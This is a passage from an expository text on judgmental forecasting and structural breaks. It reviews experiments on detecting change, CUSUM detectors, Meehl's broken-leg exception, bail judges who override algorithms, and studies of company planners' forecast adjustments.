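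Wang and colleagues replied that Massey and Wu had already dealt with such explanations. The earlier experiments used median answers, which random error distorts less than it does averages, and the second study matched the correct answers across settings. They also said that comparing rival models was not their main aim. The results from the matched sequences are good evidence against the idea that people shade their final estimates towards 50 per cent, because the correct estimate was the same in every setting. But they do not rule out the objection about the inputs, because someone who treats every switch chance as roughly average will make exactly the errors that Massey and Wu found with those sequences.

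*Learning to Detect Change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) assigned each of 240 participants to a single setting for all 20 trials, so they had no other settings to average with. The same pattern of over- and underreaction appeared, though it was somewhat weaker than in Massey and Wu's first study. A pull towards the average across an experiment's settings can therefore explain at most part of system neglect.

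People may instead rely partly on a general sense of how informative evidence usually is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested this in a setting where nothing could change. They told 500 people that two states were equally likely and gave them one clue of known accuracy, so a clue that was right 55 per cent of the time should have made them 55 per cent confident in the state it pointed to. People read too much into clues that were right less than 60 per cent of the time, and too little into those that were right at least two-thirds of the time. They treated the weakest clues as about twice as strong as they were. At least part of system neglect is therefore a general difficulty in judging evidence, whether or not anything can change.

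The same study found that betting and option prices move too much long before an event, when news is of little help in predicting the result, and too little shortly before it. *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon* (Halperin and Mazlish, 2025) found a related pattern in surveys of economic forecasts from 89 countries. Average expectations underreact at horizons of a year or less and overreact at two years or more.

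Practice helps only a little. Li and colleagues paid participants according to their accuracy, and over the 20 trials earnings rose from 84 to 87 per cent of what participants would have earned by following Bayes' rule. Most of the improvement came where the balls gave a clear signal. In noisy settings, the ball after a suspicious one often points the other way whether or not there has been a switch, so participants learn little from it. A planner who has spent years on a noisy product may have learned less from that experience than they think.

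### Automatic detectors

Factories have long used a simple procedure to decide when a process has changed. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up deviations and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides, gives the rule for a rise. Applied to a fall in coffee sales, it is

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + shortfall − *k*),

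where the shortfall is the forecast minus actual sales. The allowance *k* stops ordinary noise from building up, and the best choice is half the size of the shift that the user wants to catch. The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit *h*. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms and slower detection.

Suppose weekly coffee sales have a standard deviation of 10 packets around a mean of 100, and the planner sets *k* at 5 and *h* at 50. The discount store opens and sales fall to 60. The total is 35 after one week and 70 after two, so the alarm sounds in the second week. If snow caused the fall and sales return to 100 the next week, the total falls by 5 a week from 35 to zero and no alarm sounds. Another week at 60 within the next four would set off the alarm.

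With these settings, a shift of one standard deviation takes an average of 10.4 periods to detect, according to the documentation of SigmaXL, a statistics program. The documentation also implies that false alarms come more than 430 periods apart on average. In the coffee shop, it would take about ten weeks on average to notice a lasting fall of 10 packets, and false alarms would average more than eight years apart. A planner with 100 products could still expect a false alarm every month or two.

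Forecasting software often uses a tracking signal, which divides the running sum of forecast errors by their average absolute size and alerts the planner when the ratio passes a limit. Both the tracking signal and the CUSUM chart work less well when the forecasting model adapts. If the mean falls by 10 packets, the four-week average is too high by 10, 7.5, 5 and 2.5 packets in successive weeks. Apart from noise, the CUSUM total peaks at 7.5, so the chart will probably miss the shift, though the forecast corrects itself after four weeks.

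In the urn task, a CUSUM is a count that goes up by one for each blue ball and down by one for each red ball, but never below zero. By the calculation above, the alarm should sound at about nine in the calm, noisy setting and at one or two in the changeable, clear one. People act as if they used about the same threshold in both, so they give false alarms in the calm setting and react late in the changeable one. A detector with one threshold for every product would make the same mistake. A detector's advantage over people is that its threshold can be set for each product from that product's record and won't shift after a frightening week.

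That record has to be good enough to tune the detector. The quoted false-alarm rates assume that the noise is known and that errors in different weeks are independent. If good weeks tend to follow good weeks and the model doesn't account for this, errors run in streaks and false alarms become more common. Grillenzoni, in *Comparison of sequential monitoring methods for environmental time series with stochastic cycle*, tunes several detectors on the past peaks and troughs of each series, which doesn't help with a product that has never had a break. The experiments above compared people with the best possible rule, and a real detector with badly chosen limits would do worse than that rule.

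### What the laboratory leaves out

Massey and Wu told their participants how often switches happen and how reliable the balls are. A planner has to estimate both, usually from a short record with few breaks. The urn task also allows at most one switch, between two known states, whereas the discount store might cut coffee sales by any amount and might close again. These differences probably make real changes harder to detect.

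Other differences between the urn task and real decisions may make real decision-makers look worse than they are. In the urn task, the penalties for reacting too early and too late are about the same, and there is no penalty for changing an estimate. A company that changes course may have to close sites or hire people with new skills, and Massey and Wu accept that such costs could justify some slowness. People could also use these costs to excuse slowness afterwards, and someone with a stake in the old state of affairs has a motive to dismiss signs of change as noise. Central banks' slowness to recognise some breaks, covered in a later section, could be interpreted either way.

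The largest omission in most of these experiments is news. Participants see only the numbers, while a real break often comes with an announcement, like the notice about the discount store. An exception is *Forecast revisions in the presence of news*, in which Lustenhouwer and Salle (2022) told participants in a simulated economy about coming changes in government spending. The participants' reactions resembled those in surveys of real forecasters.

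Companies can also have information about a change and misjudge whether it will last, as in two cases that Massey and Wu recount. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chip makers moving to a manufacturing method based on X-rays, took this for a fundamental shift in the technology and moved significant resources to follow them, but the shift did not come. A decade earlier, the bicycle maker Schwinn had watched mountain bikes become popular and dismissed them as a fad. This mistake lost the company its lead in the American market and contributed to its eventual bankruptcy. Massey and Wu warn against reading too much into such stories, because people pick them out once they know the ending.

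## Knowledge the model does not have

Participants in the urn experiments could use only the colours of the balls. The coffee planner has also read the notice about the discount store, which the four-week average does not take into account. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about how useful such extra knowledge is. In their studies, which were mostly of predictions about students, patients and prisoners, people who relied on their extra knowledge predicted poorly.

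### The professor with the broken leg

In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared an equation with counsellors at predicting college grades, in what Grove and Meehl (1996) believe was the first such test. The equation used each student's school record and one aptitude test. The counsellors had both of those, along with further tests, a long questionnaire and an interview. The equation predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

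The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular delinquent from such a home does not necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of doing so. Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, took up the dispute in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He accepted that a clinician might see something special in a case, but he wanted to count how often clinicians were right when they said so. He found about twenty studies, and in all but one the statistical method was at least as accurate as the clinicians. His 1996 review with William Grove covered 136 studies. By Armstrong and Collopy's count, the model did better in 64, the experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were ties.

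Meehl also described a case in which anyone should abandon the equation. Suppose it gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but you know that he broke his leg this morning. The equation has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data. Forecasters now use the term "broken-leg cue" for a rare, decisive fact about the case at hand that the model does not contain.

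Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to this exception in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). In a few earlier studies, clinicians had seen the statistical conclusion and could change it. In all of them, the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had made no changes. They found too many exceptions, and more of their changes were wrong than right.

Because real exceptions are rare, a few false ones are enough to cancel the gain from spotting them. Suppose an equation predicts whether each of 100 professors will go to the cinema, and is right about 80. Two of the 20 it gets wrong have broken legs. A sociologist who overrides the equation for those two raises the score to 82. If he also overrides it for six professors who looked tired, and his hunches are no better than chance, he will on average spoil about five correct predictions and repair one, which lowers the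 score to about 78. On average, four such hunches would be enough to cancel the gain from the two broken legs.

Economic forecasters seem to have the same weakness. In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie split each forecast revision in the American Survey of Professional Forecasters into a part due to public data and a remainder. Forecasters overreacted to the remainder for almost every variable and horizon. The remainder is everything the measured public signals don't explain, so it may include errors as well as private information.

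Meehl set strict conditions for what counted as a "broken leg" case. Anyone can verify that a leg is broken, a broken leg almost always keeps a person at home, and the prediction does not depend on a doubtful theory of personality. A clinician's impression that a patient is hiding his anger meets none of these conditions.

### When the cinema burns down

Suppose that the professor's leg is fine but the cinema has burned down. The equation is now wrong about every professor to whom it gives a high probability, and it will be wrong every night until the cinema reopens. This is a structural break, and it is the strongest form of Meehl's exception because one missing fact makes all these forecasts wrong at once. The sociologist does not need to be good at picking out unusual professors, because one phone call can confirm whether there was a fire and so correct dozens of predictions. The call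 is worth making because acting on a false rumour would introduce just as many errors.

The 136 studies contain little evidence about this case because they compare one person or case with another and do not follow a series through a change. Armstrong and Collopy knew of no similar count for time series, but their impression was that judgment beats economic models for short-range forecasts.

### Knowing the business and reading the chart

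Sanders and Ritzman (1992), in *The need for contextual and technical knowledge in judgmental forecasting*, tested the effects of two kinds of knowledge separately, using one-day-ahead forecasts of demand at a warehouse. Contextual knowledge comes from working with the products, and technical knowledge from formal training in forecasting methods and data analysis. Forecasts based on contextual knowledge were the most accurate, better even than the statistical benchmark, and their advantage was greatest for the most variable series. Technical knowledge did little to improve accuracy.

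The link with variability makes sense if the people who worked there could anticipate some of the variation. A sudden jump in shipments looks like noise in the record, but someone at the warehouse may have heard about the order the day before. This also limits how widely the result applies, since few forecasters have such good information and need to look only one day ahead.

Sanders and Ritzman later averaged people's forecasts with statistical ones in *Bringing judgment into combination forecasts* (1995). The combination was again better when the people's forecasts were contextual, and those forecasts deserved more weight when the series was more variable. An earlier test, *On Knowing When to Switch from Quantitative to Judgemental Forecasts* (1991), is more relevant to structural breaks. On real business series, judgment was better than statistical methods at estimating when a temporary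 change would start, how large it would be and how long it would last, but statistical methods were better while nothing was changing. A simple rule for switching between them reduced the error significantly.

Skill at reading charts has a weaker record. In *Comparing for Different Time Series Methods the Value of Technical Expertise* (Carbone, Andersen and colleagues, 1983), experts and people with limited training forecast 25 series with three statistical methods. Neither expertise nor judgmental adjustment improved accuracy much. The participants knew only each series' title and dates, and their adjustments tended to make the forecasts worse, according to Armstrong and Collopy.

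*Accuracy of judgmental forecasts* (Sanders, 1992) used artificial series, so forecasters had no context to draw on. Their judgment was less accurate than statistical methods and more biased. Revising a statistical forecast did help on some series with little noise, and Armstrong and Collopy add that it helped especially when the history contained a step. A person looking at a chart can see that the level has moved while a slow model is still adjusting. But intercept correction or a shorter memory would correct the forecast in much the same way, so a person has little advantage here over a model that adapts.

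### What people do with a known event

People who know about an event that the model omits can still do badly at turning that knowledge into a numerical forecast. In *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, Goodwin and Fildes (1999) gave participants artificial sales series in which occasional promotions disturbed a regular pattern. They varied the noise, the complexity of the pattern and the usefulness of the information about the promotions. Some participants also saw a statistical forecast, which covered only the regular pattern. They changed this forecast in ordinary periods, when it was reliable, and ignored it in promotion periods, when they should have used it as the starting point for an adjustment. Seeing it improved their forecasts under some conditions, but by much less than it could have.

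For promotions, many of the forecasters seem to have copied the sales from the most similar past promotion. Copying past sales instead of the percentage change gives a poor forecast if normal sales have since risen or fallen. Suppose the coffee shop was selling 80 packets a week three years ago, and sales fell to 56 when a rival opened nearby. If another rival opens now, when the shop sells 100 packets a week, a planner who copies the old figure forecasts 56, while one who applies the 30 per cent fall forecasts 70.

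*Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations* reports another promotion experiment, in which people forecast too low for promotion periods and too high for normal ones. A statistical forecast made their answers less erratic but corrected neither bias. In *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal (2015) asked participants to adjust a baseline for a coming promotion and gave them statements for and against its success. Participants weighed the positive and negative statements against each other but generally underestimated the promotion's effect. The size and date of the last promotion influenced them strongly, although neither was relevant. Fildes and colleagues point out that promotions can be so rare that forecasters get few chances to learn what affects them, and a break like the discount store is rarer still. The next section covers field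 data on such adjustments by company planners.

### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Overrides are hard to score because the outcome is often missing. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to score them in bail decisions in a large American city. Judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and the law's aim is to release most people while limiting missed court dates and new arrests. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its release recommendations and 54 per cent of its detention recommendations.

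Some judges are more lenient than others, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants in 100, the benchmark was the misconduct expected from the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Some of those 80 would have been in jail, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved on release. But the court's rota assigned judges to defendants almost at random, so the researchers could plot misconduct against release rates across judges and extend the line to a release rate of 100%.

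The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges. About 90 per cent of the judges had more misconduct among the defendants they released than the algorithm would have had, and 69 per cent (with a standard error of 14 points) did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of its usual level. Compared with a more sophisticated algorithm, 95 per cent of the judges did worse.

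The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, and luck does not fully explain this, since a judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. The better judges overrode the algorithm no less often than the others and had no more experience. Former police officers were less likely to be among them, and no other background trait clearly mattered.

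Both groups used the algorithm's own inputs, such as age and past arrests, in nearly the same way. Angelova and colleagues predicted each group's decisions from those inputs alone. The better judges did better than their predicted decisions, so the other information they used was useful, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which predict misconduct poorly, and more lenient on those with officially noted aggravating factors, which predict it well. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

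The weaker judges also reacted to alarming but irrelevant news. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed.

These contrasts are less firm than the headline figures. The "high-skill" group includes every judge with an estimated probability below 90 per cent of doing worse than the algorithm, so some of them probably did. Most judges also decided from a written report before the hearing, so a better model could have included much of the information that only they used. The data end in March 2020, when the city suspended the algorithm because of the pandemic. The study therefore measures how well judges spot individual broken legs in fairly settled times, and can't show how they would have done after a structural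 break. A later section covers people who oversee AI systems after the data have changed.

### Asking only for the missing piece

If most of the damage comes from people reworking what the model already handles well, one remedy is to ask them only about what it handles poorly. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compared the usual approach of asking people for a forecast with asking them how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that they have and the algorithm does not use. They call the second answer the private information adjustment.

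A simplified version of their argument uses the coffee shop. Suppose that news only the planner hears changes weekly sales by amounts with a standard deviation of 20 packets, and that the model handles everything else correctly. Without the planner, the news adds 20² = 400 to the mean squared error. A planner asked for a whole forecast makes random errors in reading the sales record and in judging the news, while a planner asked only for the effect of the news makes only the errors in judging it. In both cases the company compares the answer with the model's forecast and scales the difference by the fraction that works best on past data. The table gives the squared error that remains.

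| Typical error in reading the sales record | Typical error in judging the news | Whole forecast | Effect of the news only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| 15 | 10 | 179 | 80 |
| 30 | 10 | 286 | 80 |
| 15 | 30 | 295 | 277 |

The narrower question helps most when the planner uses historical data inconsistently but judges new information well. It makes no difference for someone who uses historical data perfectly, and little for someone who judges new information poorly. Ibrahim and colleagues proved results of this form and found support for them in controlled experiments with students and paid online workers.

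The method requires the planner to know what the model already includes. If the regression has a price variable and the planner adds 15 packets for next week's price cut, the forecast counts the price cut twice. Armstrong and Collopy had suggested a similar method in 1998, in which experts state their adjustment before they see the model's forecast. They knew of no test of the idea at the time.

### How the advantage expires

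The planner's knowledge is worth most on the day before the discount store opens. Each week of sales after that is evidence about the same thing. Suppose that the planner expects a fall of 40 packets, with a standard deviation of 15 around that guess, and that weekly sales vary around their level with a standard deviation of 10. After *n* weeks at the new level, the best estimate of the fall is a weighted average of the planner's guess and the fall seen in the data, and the weight on the guess is

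100 / (100 + 225*n*).

The guess gets all the weight before the opening, 31 per cent after one week, 10 per cent after four and less than 4 per cent after twelve. By then the sales record contains nearly everything that the notice implied, so the guess adds little even though the planner was not wrong. Armstrong and Collopy argue more generally that a time series already reflects past changes, so knowledge of the field helps mainly with recent or pending ones.

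A planner who keeps subtracting 40 packets, as in the first coffee table, eventually counts the new store twice, because the baseline comes to include its effect. A fixed adjustment improves the forecast only while the gap between the baseline and the true level is more than half the adjustment. With exponential smoothing that corrects 30 per cent of each error, the gap is 40 packets in the first week, 28 in the second and just under 20 in the third. In the third week, subtracting 40 therefore makes the forecast slightly worse on average. If the method corrects only 10 per cent of each error, the adjustment helps for seven weeks.

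The planner's advantage over the model lasts longer if the software discards unusually low weeks as outliers, because those weeks are the evidence of the new discount store's effect. The advantage can also return in the first December after the store opens. The model has no data from a December with the store open, so a planner who knows that it sells cheap Christmas hampers can again improve the forecast.

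### What to check before adjusting

Before the outcome is known, a planner should be able to state the fact behind an adjustment with a date and a place, such as "a discount store opens across the road on 3 March" rather than "the market feels soft." The model must also not already account for that fact, either as a variable or through its effect on recent sales.

A company with good records can test whether a planner tends to know such things. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) test whether experts can distinguish between cases that look the same to an algorithm. In the coffee example, the company would take all the weeks with a baseline of 100 packets and check whether sales were higher in the weeks the planner marked up than in those the planner marked down. In an X-ray task, they found that human judgment could improve the algorithm's predictions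 for nearly 30 per cent of patients, and that their method could identify those patients in advance.

The fact should also be connected to the outcome by a known mechanism. For example, customers who can buy the same coffee for less across the road will often do so. The weaker bail judges had specific facts that were missing from the algorithm, such as an out-of-state address, but those facts had little to do with misconduct.

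The size of the effect is often the hardest part to judge. Armstrong and Collopy describe a study of 15 arts performances in which experts revised a model's forecasts. The experts were right about the direction 12 times, but their changes were so large that accuracy did not improve on average. Earlier cases can limit the size of an adjustment. If openings near the chain's other shops cut coffee sales by 15 to 45 packets a week, subtracting 25 in the first week is more accurate than leaving the baseline unadjusted for any fall in that range, because 25 is less than twice the smallest fall. Subtracting 40 would be more accurate than subtracting 25 if the fall were large, but worse than no adjustment if it were only 15. For a break with no earlier cases, such as the first weeks of a pandemic, the planner may know the direction but have no such limit.

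## What happens when company planners adjust forecasts

Planners in companies with thousands of products routinely change forecasts, but they seldom have information as clear as the notice about the discount store. Some companies keep records that let researchers check whether the changes helped. Planners usually improve a forecast when they lower it but often make it worse when they raise it.

### From the software to the final forecast

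*Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2021) describes how a British subsidiary of an American drug company made its forecasts over fifteen years. At the start, in 2004, three logistics managers forecast monthly demand for about 350 products, two months ahead. The software fitted a trend to past sales and extended it. If the line did not look right, a manager changed the number of past months that the software used, or dragged the line with the mouse. The altered baseline then went to one of 17 monthly review meetings, where the product manager and colleagues from marketing and finance could change it again, officially to add "market intelligence", such as news of a tender or a competitor's plans.

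Altering the baseline by hand barely improved accuracy. The company had not kept the software's original forecasts, so the researchers recreated them with a similar program. The recreated forecasts had a median error of 14.8 per cent of actual sales, against 14.5 per cent for the managers' versions. The changes managers made in the meetings helped more. They changed 62 per cent of the baselines and reduced the median error by 3 percentage points, though only 51 per cent of the forecasts improved. The meetings took about 80 hours of managers' time every month.

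### Four companies, up and down

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from the drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. Adjustments improved average accuracy at the three manufacturers but not at the retailer. Larger adjustments tended to help more, small ones often did harm, and upward ones were much less likely to help than downward ones.

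*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper, gives more detail on the same companies. The manufacturers forecast monthly and adjusted between 61 and 92 per cent of their forecasts. The retailer forecast weekly and adjusted 14 per cent in one product group and 8 per cent in another. Most of the data came from the retailer, so planners had adjusted only 19 per cent of all the forecasts. The table shows the average error of the adjusted forecasts as a percentage of actual sales, leaving out the most extreme cases.

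| Forecasts that planners changed | Baseline | After adjustment | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised (4,013) | 29.1 | 39.6 | 39.8 |
| Manufacturers, lowered (3,392) | 46.9 | 26.6 | 41.4 |
| Retailer, raised (3,049) | 32.1 | 64.9 | 27.6 |
| Retailer, lowered (2,409) | 40.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 |

The manufacturers' planners beat both the baseline and the no-change forecast only when they lowered a forecast. The retailer's planners also improved the forecasts they lowered, but repeating last week's sales would have been even more accurate. Their software was a weak benchmark, so beating it was a small achievement.

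When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the median error fell from 20.2 to 17.6 per cent, but the average error rose by more than ten percentage points. Most of the added error therefore came from a minority of increases that were badly wrong.

These planners were also fairly good at noticing which forecasts needed to change. The baselines they raised had been about 10 per cent too low at the median, but they raised them too far, to about 9 per cent too high. At the retailer, the baselines that planners raised had no median error, and the final forecasts were 39 per cent too high. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews earlier research at a British healthcare company, which likewise found that managers were good at picking out inaccurate forecasts but tended to revise them too optimistically.

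Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, calculate that adjustments lowered the manufacturers' average error by 3.6 percentage points, and that a ban on upward adjustments would have raised the gain to over 20 points. The larger figure averages only the downward adjustments. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners originally changed, the gain would be about 9 points, still two and a half times what they achieved. However, few companies could forbid planners to raise a forecast before a promotion.

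### Small changes and large ones

The size of an adjustment is a rough guide to how much the planner knows. A planner who doubles a forecast has to defend it if sales disappoint, so they probably have a good reason. At the manufacturers, the larger half of the upward adjustments went in the right direction 74 per cent of the time. The smaller half did so 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

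Suppose the coffee shop's baseline forecast of 100 packets is right on average and weekly sales vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. A planner who adds 5 packets without any information to justify it will improve the forecast in 40 per cent of weeks, often enough for the change to seem useful. But the mean absolute error will rise from 8 packets to 9.

At the drug company, large adjustments tended to improve forecasts only when they were downward. Fildes and Goodwin measured forecast value added there as the percentage by which adjustment reduced the mean absolute error, so a negative figure means adjustment made forecasts worse.

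| Size of the adjustment, relative to the baseline | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 per cent | −10.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 to 50 per cent | −2.8 | 25.1 |
| 50 to 100 per cent | −9.9 | 69.5 |

For large increases, the paper reports a loss of 26.3 per cent in its text but 9.9 per cent in its table. Either way, the increases made the forecasts worse. The 69.5 per cent gain comes from only 79 forecasts. Some planners went further and cut a forecast to zero, which led to substantial errors when customers kept buying.

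Part of the contrast between raising and lowering forecasts could come from measuring errors as percentages of sales, which makes forecasts that are too high look worse. A forecast of 100 is 100 per cent out if sales are 50, but only 50 per cent out if sales are 200. However, the drug company's table shows the same contrast with errors measured in units of the product.

Downward changes can also appear accurate because they reduce the stock available to sell. If customers want 80 packets of coffee but the planner forecasts and orders only 60, the shop sells 60 and the forecast looks perfect. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* finds that shops would cause fewer of their own empty shelves if certain downward changes to automatic orders were blocked. These are the changes prone to what the study calls censorship bias, the mistake of reading low sales as low demand when the shelf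 had run short. The drug company used order data to correct its sales history for shortages, so its large gains from downward changes are probably real.

### Six datasets together

The pooled study introduced earlier analyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies together. Fildes and colleagues confirmed that upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse and that downward adjustments, particularly large ones, typically helped. They found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or of little use for predicting sales.

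Adjustment improved forecasts for just over half of products overall, but the results varied widely between companies. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, quote figures from a 2023 version of the study, in which adjustment improved accuracy by between 16.5 and 84.4 per cent across the datasets, and bias by between 37.5 and 77.5 per cent. These are most likely the shares of products that improved, since an 84 per cent cut in error would be extraordinary. If so, adjustment made forecasts worse for most products in one company and better for most in another. A company therefore cannot tell from the average whether its own planners' adjustments are worth making.

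The large gains from lowering forecasts seem to conflict with the weak evidence that planners had outside knowledge. One explanation is that planners were often correcting for a slow or badly tuned model, which takes no outside knowledge. In the four companies, the adjustments that helped most moved the forecast in the same direction as the latest change in sales. They cut the median error by 6 percentage points when sales had just risen and by 12 points when sales had just fallen, while adjustments in the opposite direction made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suspected that the event behind the adjustment was already affecting sales and continued into the next period. A model that adapts quickly would have captured some of that gain without an adjustment.

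### Why planners raise forecasts too much

Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 34 per cent went in the wrong direction and another 32 per cent went too far. The simplest explanation is wishful thinking, since planners hear about a promotion from the sales and marketing colleagues who designed it. Delayed promotions do not explain the errors. If the promotions had taken effect a month late, a wrong increase would usually have been followed by a right one, but 43 per cent of the increases that planners made straight after a wrong adjustment were also wrong.

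Targets distort forecasts too, though not always upwards. Sales staff whose bonus depends on beating the forecast have a reason to keep it low, and managers who fear running out of stock have a reason to push it up. The retailer's planners often entered the stock they wanted instead of the sales they expected, for example by raising a forecast of 500 units to 550 to be safe. Fildes and Goodwin accept that the scores in the table are therefore unfair to these planners. But the planners called the figures forecasts, so other managers could easily have read them as expected sales.

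Professionals find it hard to separate forecasting demand from deciding how much to order, even in an experiment. Fahimnia and colleagues gave forecasting tasks to 313 people in Australia and the Netherlands, more than 85 per cent of them experienced forecasters. They varied the service level, meaning how often stock should be enough to meet demand, between 85 and 98.5 per cent. The service level should affect how much a shop orders, but not how much it expects customers to want. When the service level was high, participants forecast too much demand, especially during promotions. Whether the product was perishable made no clear difference, although unsold perishable goods go to waste.

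Fildes and Goodwin also suspected that planners made many tiny changes to show that they were still doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts early on the agenda and tend to approve the later ones as they are, which would make no sense if the changes were based on the information. People in these meetings had an explanation for nearly every movement in a sales graph. At the drug company, one person attributed a rise in November to wholesalers building up stock, said that November was always better, and then remembered that it had not been the year before.

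In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) report from the pooled data that a large recent error also prompts planners to adjust forecasts. Like the participants in the urn experiments, the planners must then decide whether the error reflects noise or a lasting change.

### After a badly wrong adjustment

A planner's own mistakes seem to have less effect. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, analysed more than 18,000 adjustments to monthly forecasts for 774 drug products, made by managers at a multinational company between 2004 and 2006. They divided each adjustment by the error it should have corrected:

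ratio = (final forecast − baseline) / (actual sales − baseline).

A perfect adjustment has a ratio of 1. An adjustment with a ratio between 0 and 2 improves the forecast. A negative ratio means the planner adjusted in the wrong direction, and a ratio above 2 means the planner overshot so far that the baseline would have been more accurate. If the coffee baseline is 100 and sales are 110, a final forecast of 105 has a ratio of 0.5 and one of 135 has a ratio of 3.5. Petropoulos and colleagues call an adjustment a "big loss" if the ratio is below −1 or above 3.

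Only 49 per cent of the planners' adjustments improved the forecast, and 25 per cent were "big losses", meaning they made it much less accurate. Overall, the final forecasts were 2.1 per cent less accurate than the software's. In the month after a big loss, adjusted forecasts were 14 per cent less accurate than the software's, and those with very large adjustments were 33 per cent less accurate. In other months, adjustment improved accuracy by 1.7 per cent.

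After a big loss, planners tended to make another large adjustment in the same direction as the failed one. The researchers had expected the opposite, an overreaction such as cutting a forecast sharply after having raised it too much. Based on the counts in the paper, 33 per cent of the adjustments that followed a big loss were big losses themselves, compared with 23 per cent of other adjustments.

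Petropoulos and colleagues tested several explanations for this persistence. If planners had been right about an event but wrong about its date, the software should have made unusually large errors when the event happened, but its errors after two big losses in a row were smaller than usual. Planners trying to avoid running out of drugs would be more likely to make steady small increases than occasional huge ones. The remaining possibility was that planners made large adjustments based on poor information and kept trusting that information after it had proved wrong.

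The ratio complicates this reading because it can be high even when the planner's error is small. If the baseline is 100 and sales are 101, a planner who forecasts 105 has a ratio of 5, which counts as a big loss although the error is only 4 packets. Big losses therefore happen most easily when the baseline is nearly right. Some products may be easy for the software to forecast, and their planners would then have big losses month after month without being stubborn. The 14 per cent figure still shows that a recent big loss is a useful warning. If the company had ignored every adjustment in the month after a big loss, its final forecasts would have been 1.1 per cent more accurate overall than the software's.

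### Correcting the planner

Biases as regular as these can be reduced by arithmetic. Fildes and colleagues fitted a rule of the form

corrected forecast = *a* × baseline + *b* × adjustment,

choosing *a* and *b* separately for each company and for increases and decreases. If past increases at the coffee shop had delivered only a quarter of what the planner promised, *b* would be about 0.25 for increases. A planner who raised the baseline from 100 to 140 would then see it come down to 110.

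They estimated the rule on roughly the first 80 per cent of each company's data and tested it on the rest. The figures are again average errors as a percentage of sales.

| Test data | Baseline | Planner's forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3 | 42.5 | 32.9 |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6 | 29.8 | 28.6 |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3 | 47.7 | 27.4 |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2 | 23.6 | 18.9 |

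The correction removed most of the harm from the increases and hardly changed the manufacturers' decreases, which were already about the right size. The manufacturers' corrected increases were only as accurate as the baseline on average, but their median error was about two points lower, so the planners did have some useful information. Fildes and colleagues also found that a debiasing procedure improved the adjusted forecasts in the pooled data.

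Cancelling the smallest half of adjustments did not work as well. It raised the average error in three of the four groups because many small decreases were in the right direction. Companies that discourage small adjustments would mainly save time.

Correcting planners' adjustments can also make those adjustments less informative. Planners who know that software will shrink their increases may exaggerate them to compensate, or stop trying. Fildes and colleagues raise both possibilities and warn that the biases may change over time.

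### How much of this applies after a break

In these studies, forecasters mostly adjusted for ordinary business events. Except at the drug company, they named promotions as the main reason for changing a forecast. A company plans its own promotions, knows when they will end and can look back at earlier ones, but someone else decided to open the discount store, and it might stay for good. The four companies' records cover 2003 to 2005 and include no upheavals like those of 2008 or 2020.

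They therefore mainly measure the harm done by intervening when little has changed, and the same habit can improve forecasts after a break. Suppose a planner cuts the coffee forecast from 100 packets to 60, again with a standard deviation of 10 in weekly sales. The cut helps only if sales are below 80, which happens about 2 per cent of the time in ordinary weeks and about 98 per cent of the time in the week the discount store opens. So a planner's poor record in calm years is weak evidence of how useful the same person would be in that week, though it does show how often they raise false alarms.

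Large adjustments most resemble responses to real change, and the results for large downward ones are encouraging. In the drug company's market, sales could fall suddenly when a patent expired and cheaper copies arrived, or when a competitor won a tender. People in the review meetings could see these structural breaks coming, which may explain some of the 70 per cent cut in error. The study does not match adjustments to their causes, so the large downward adjustments could equally have been responses to temporary shortages or a bad baseline.

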